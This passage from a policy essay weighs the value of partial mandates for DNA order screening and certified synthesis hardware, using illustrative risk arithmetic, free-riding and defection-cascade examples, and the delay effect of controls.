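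These amounts are much less certain than they look. Nobody knows how often a rare biological disaster will happen, and RAND acknowledges that its results depend on its assumptions about screening's effectiveness and the cost of delayed research. It also says it did not quantify the spread of screening abroad, so the 50% is only a rough guide. Sentinel Bio, which works to expand DNA screening, partly funded the study through a gift. RAND probably overstated one cost, though. It assumed that checking a customer after a flagged order costs €100, while some companies put a customer check at $20.

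### A calculation with invented numbers

To combine all the harms in a simple calculation, suppose that 30% of a country's risk comes from attacks that need a device inside its borders, 30% from harms that people can prepare abroad and carry in, and 40% from attacks at a distance. In each group, only some attacks have to pass a domestic check, such as a certified synthesiser or DNA order screening.

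| Type of harm | Share of risk | Must pass a domestic check | Must pass one after attackers move abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device inside the country | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prepared abroad and carried in | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| At a distance | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If each check stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, the total risk falls by

0.9 × (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.45

The mandate removes 45% of the risk. If attackers respond by moving their preparations abroad and halve the last two fractions, the reduction is

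0.9 × (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.35

A country that requires certified hardware keeps more than three-quarters of the protection when uncertified hardware sits abroad, mainly because attacks that need a local device cannot be launched from there. A country worried mostly about cyberattacks would keep much less.

The formula can also help a government decide where to spend money. After attackers have moved abroad, perfect domestic checks would raise the reduction only from 35% to 38.5%. If the government instead put checks on power stations, banks and other targets, so that half of all remote attacks had to pass one wherever they started, the reduction would be 49%, even if every check still missed one attack in ten.

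This calculation is weak because it assumes that each attacker tries only once. A check that independently stops 90% of attempts will stop only 59% of attackers who try five times (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With that figure, and with attackers moving abroad, the risk falls by only 23%. The police can prevent this loss of protection if companies promptly report refused orders, so that a first attempt leads to an investigation, but not if a machine refuses a job without reporting it.

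### Competitors that do not have to comply

Uncertified hardware abroad also makes a mandate harder to keep. RAND describes a similar problem in the DNA trade, where companies that screen thoroughly may have higher costs or slower delivery than those that do not, so some customers move their orders. Over time, this free-riding between companies gives even those that believe in screening less reason to invest in it.

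This pressure seems manageable for DNA synthesis. Synthesis is a small part of research spending, and large suppliers already screen in several countries. RAND found that a mandate would do more harm than good only if far more research left the EU than RAND expects, though its analysis did not fully count long-term effects on innovation.

Manufacturers' behaviour also suggests that they can afford screening. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI helped to organise the letter. A law would put the signatories' domestic competitors under the same obligation. It would not help the signatories compete in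 foreign markets against suppliers that do not screen, and NTI's preferred law would require American companies to keep screening there.

A limit on training AI models would be much harder to sustain, because Scher and colleagues expect foreign developers to catch up quickly with a country that pauses alone. American companies under the limit could lose customers and engineers to foreign rivals, and their government might fear losing a military advantage. Both would then have reason to push for repeal.

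One departure can cause others, because a state that leaves becomes another unrestricted competitor. Suppose five states have adopted a mandate and would tolerate costs of up to 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and each departure raises the cost for those that remain by 0.1. If the cost starts at 1.05, nobody leaves. If it starts slightly higher, at 1.15, the first state leaves and the cost rises to 1.25, which is too much for the second. The third, fourth and fifth then leave for the same reason. This is the tipping effect of trade restrictions in reverse.

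A government under this pressure might weaken its enforcement rather than leave openly. It could grant more exemptions, inspect less often or delay updates to the specification, and other members might take years to notice. Members can reduce the pressure by restricting trade with non-members or limiting the mandate to the few most dangerous activities. A narrower mandate is easier to keep but stops fewer attacks.

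### Delay and less capable attackers

Supporters of partial mandates reply that a control can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, because it can delay a disaster and limit the number of people able to cause one.

Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and a mandate delays attacks by cutting this by 35%, to 1.3%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack falls from 18% to 12%, and the average wait for the first rises from 50 years to 77. But over a century, an attack remains more likely than not, at 73% instead of 87%. This delay is therefore most useful if governments use it to improve other defences, such as the vaccines and hospitals that Gronvall recommends or the checks on power stations. It is less useful if attackers' tools improve faster than those defences.

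Partial controls should also stop many people. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Science that the new American policy will make DNA harder to misuse, even though he thinks it covers too few buyers. Someone who acts alone may have no foreign laboratory, no contacts in the trade and no company through which to import a machine, so a rule that covers only local suppliers may be as effective against them as a worldwide one.

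But the proportion of attackers stopped can overstate the protection. Suppose a mandate stops nine out of ten potential attackers, and the tenth is a well-funded group responsible for half of the expected harm. The mandate then removes half of the expected harm, not 90%. This matters most for synthesisers, since such a group might need only one.
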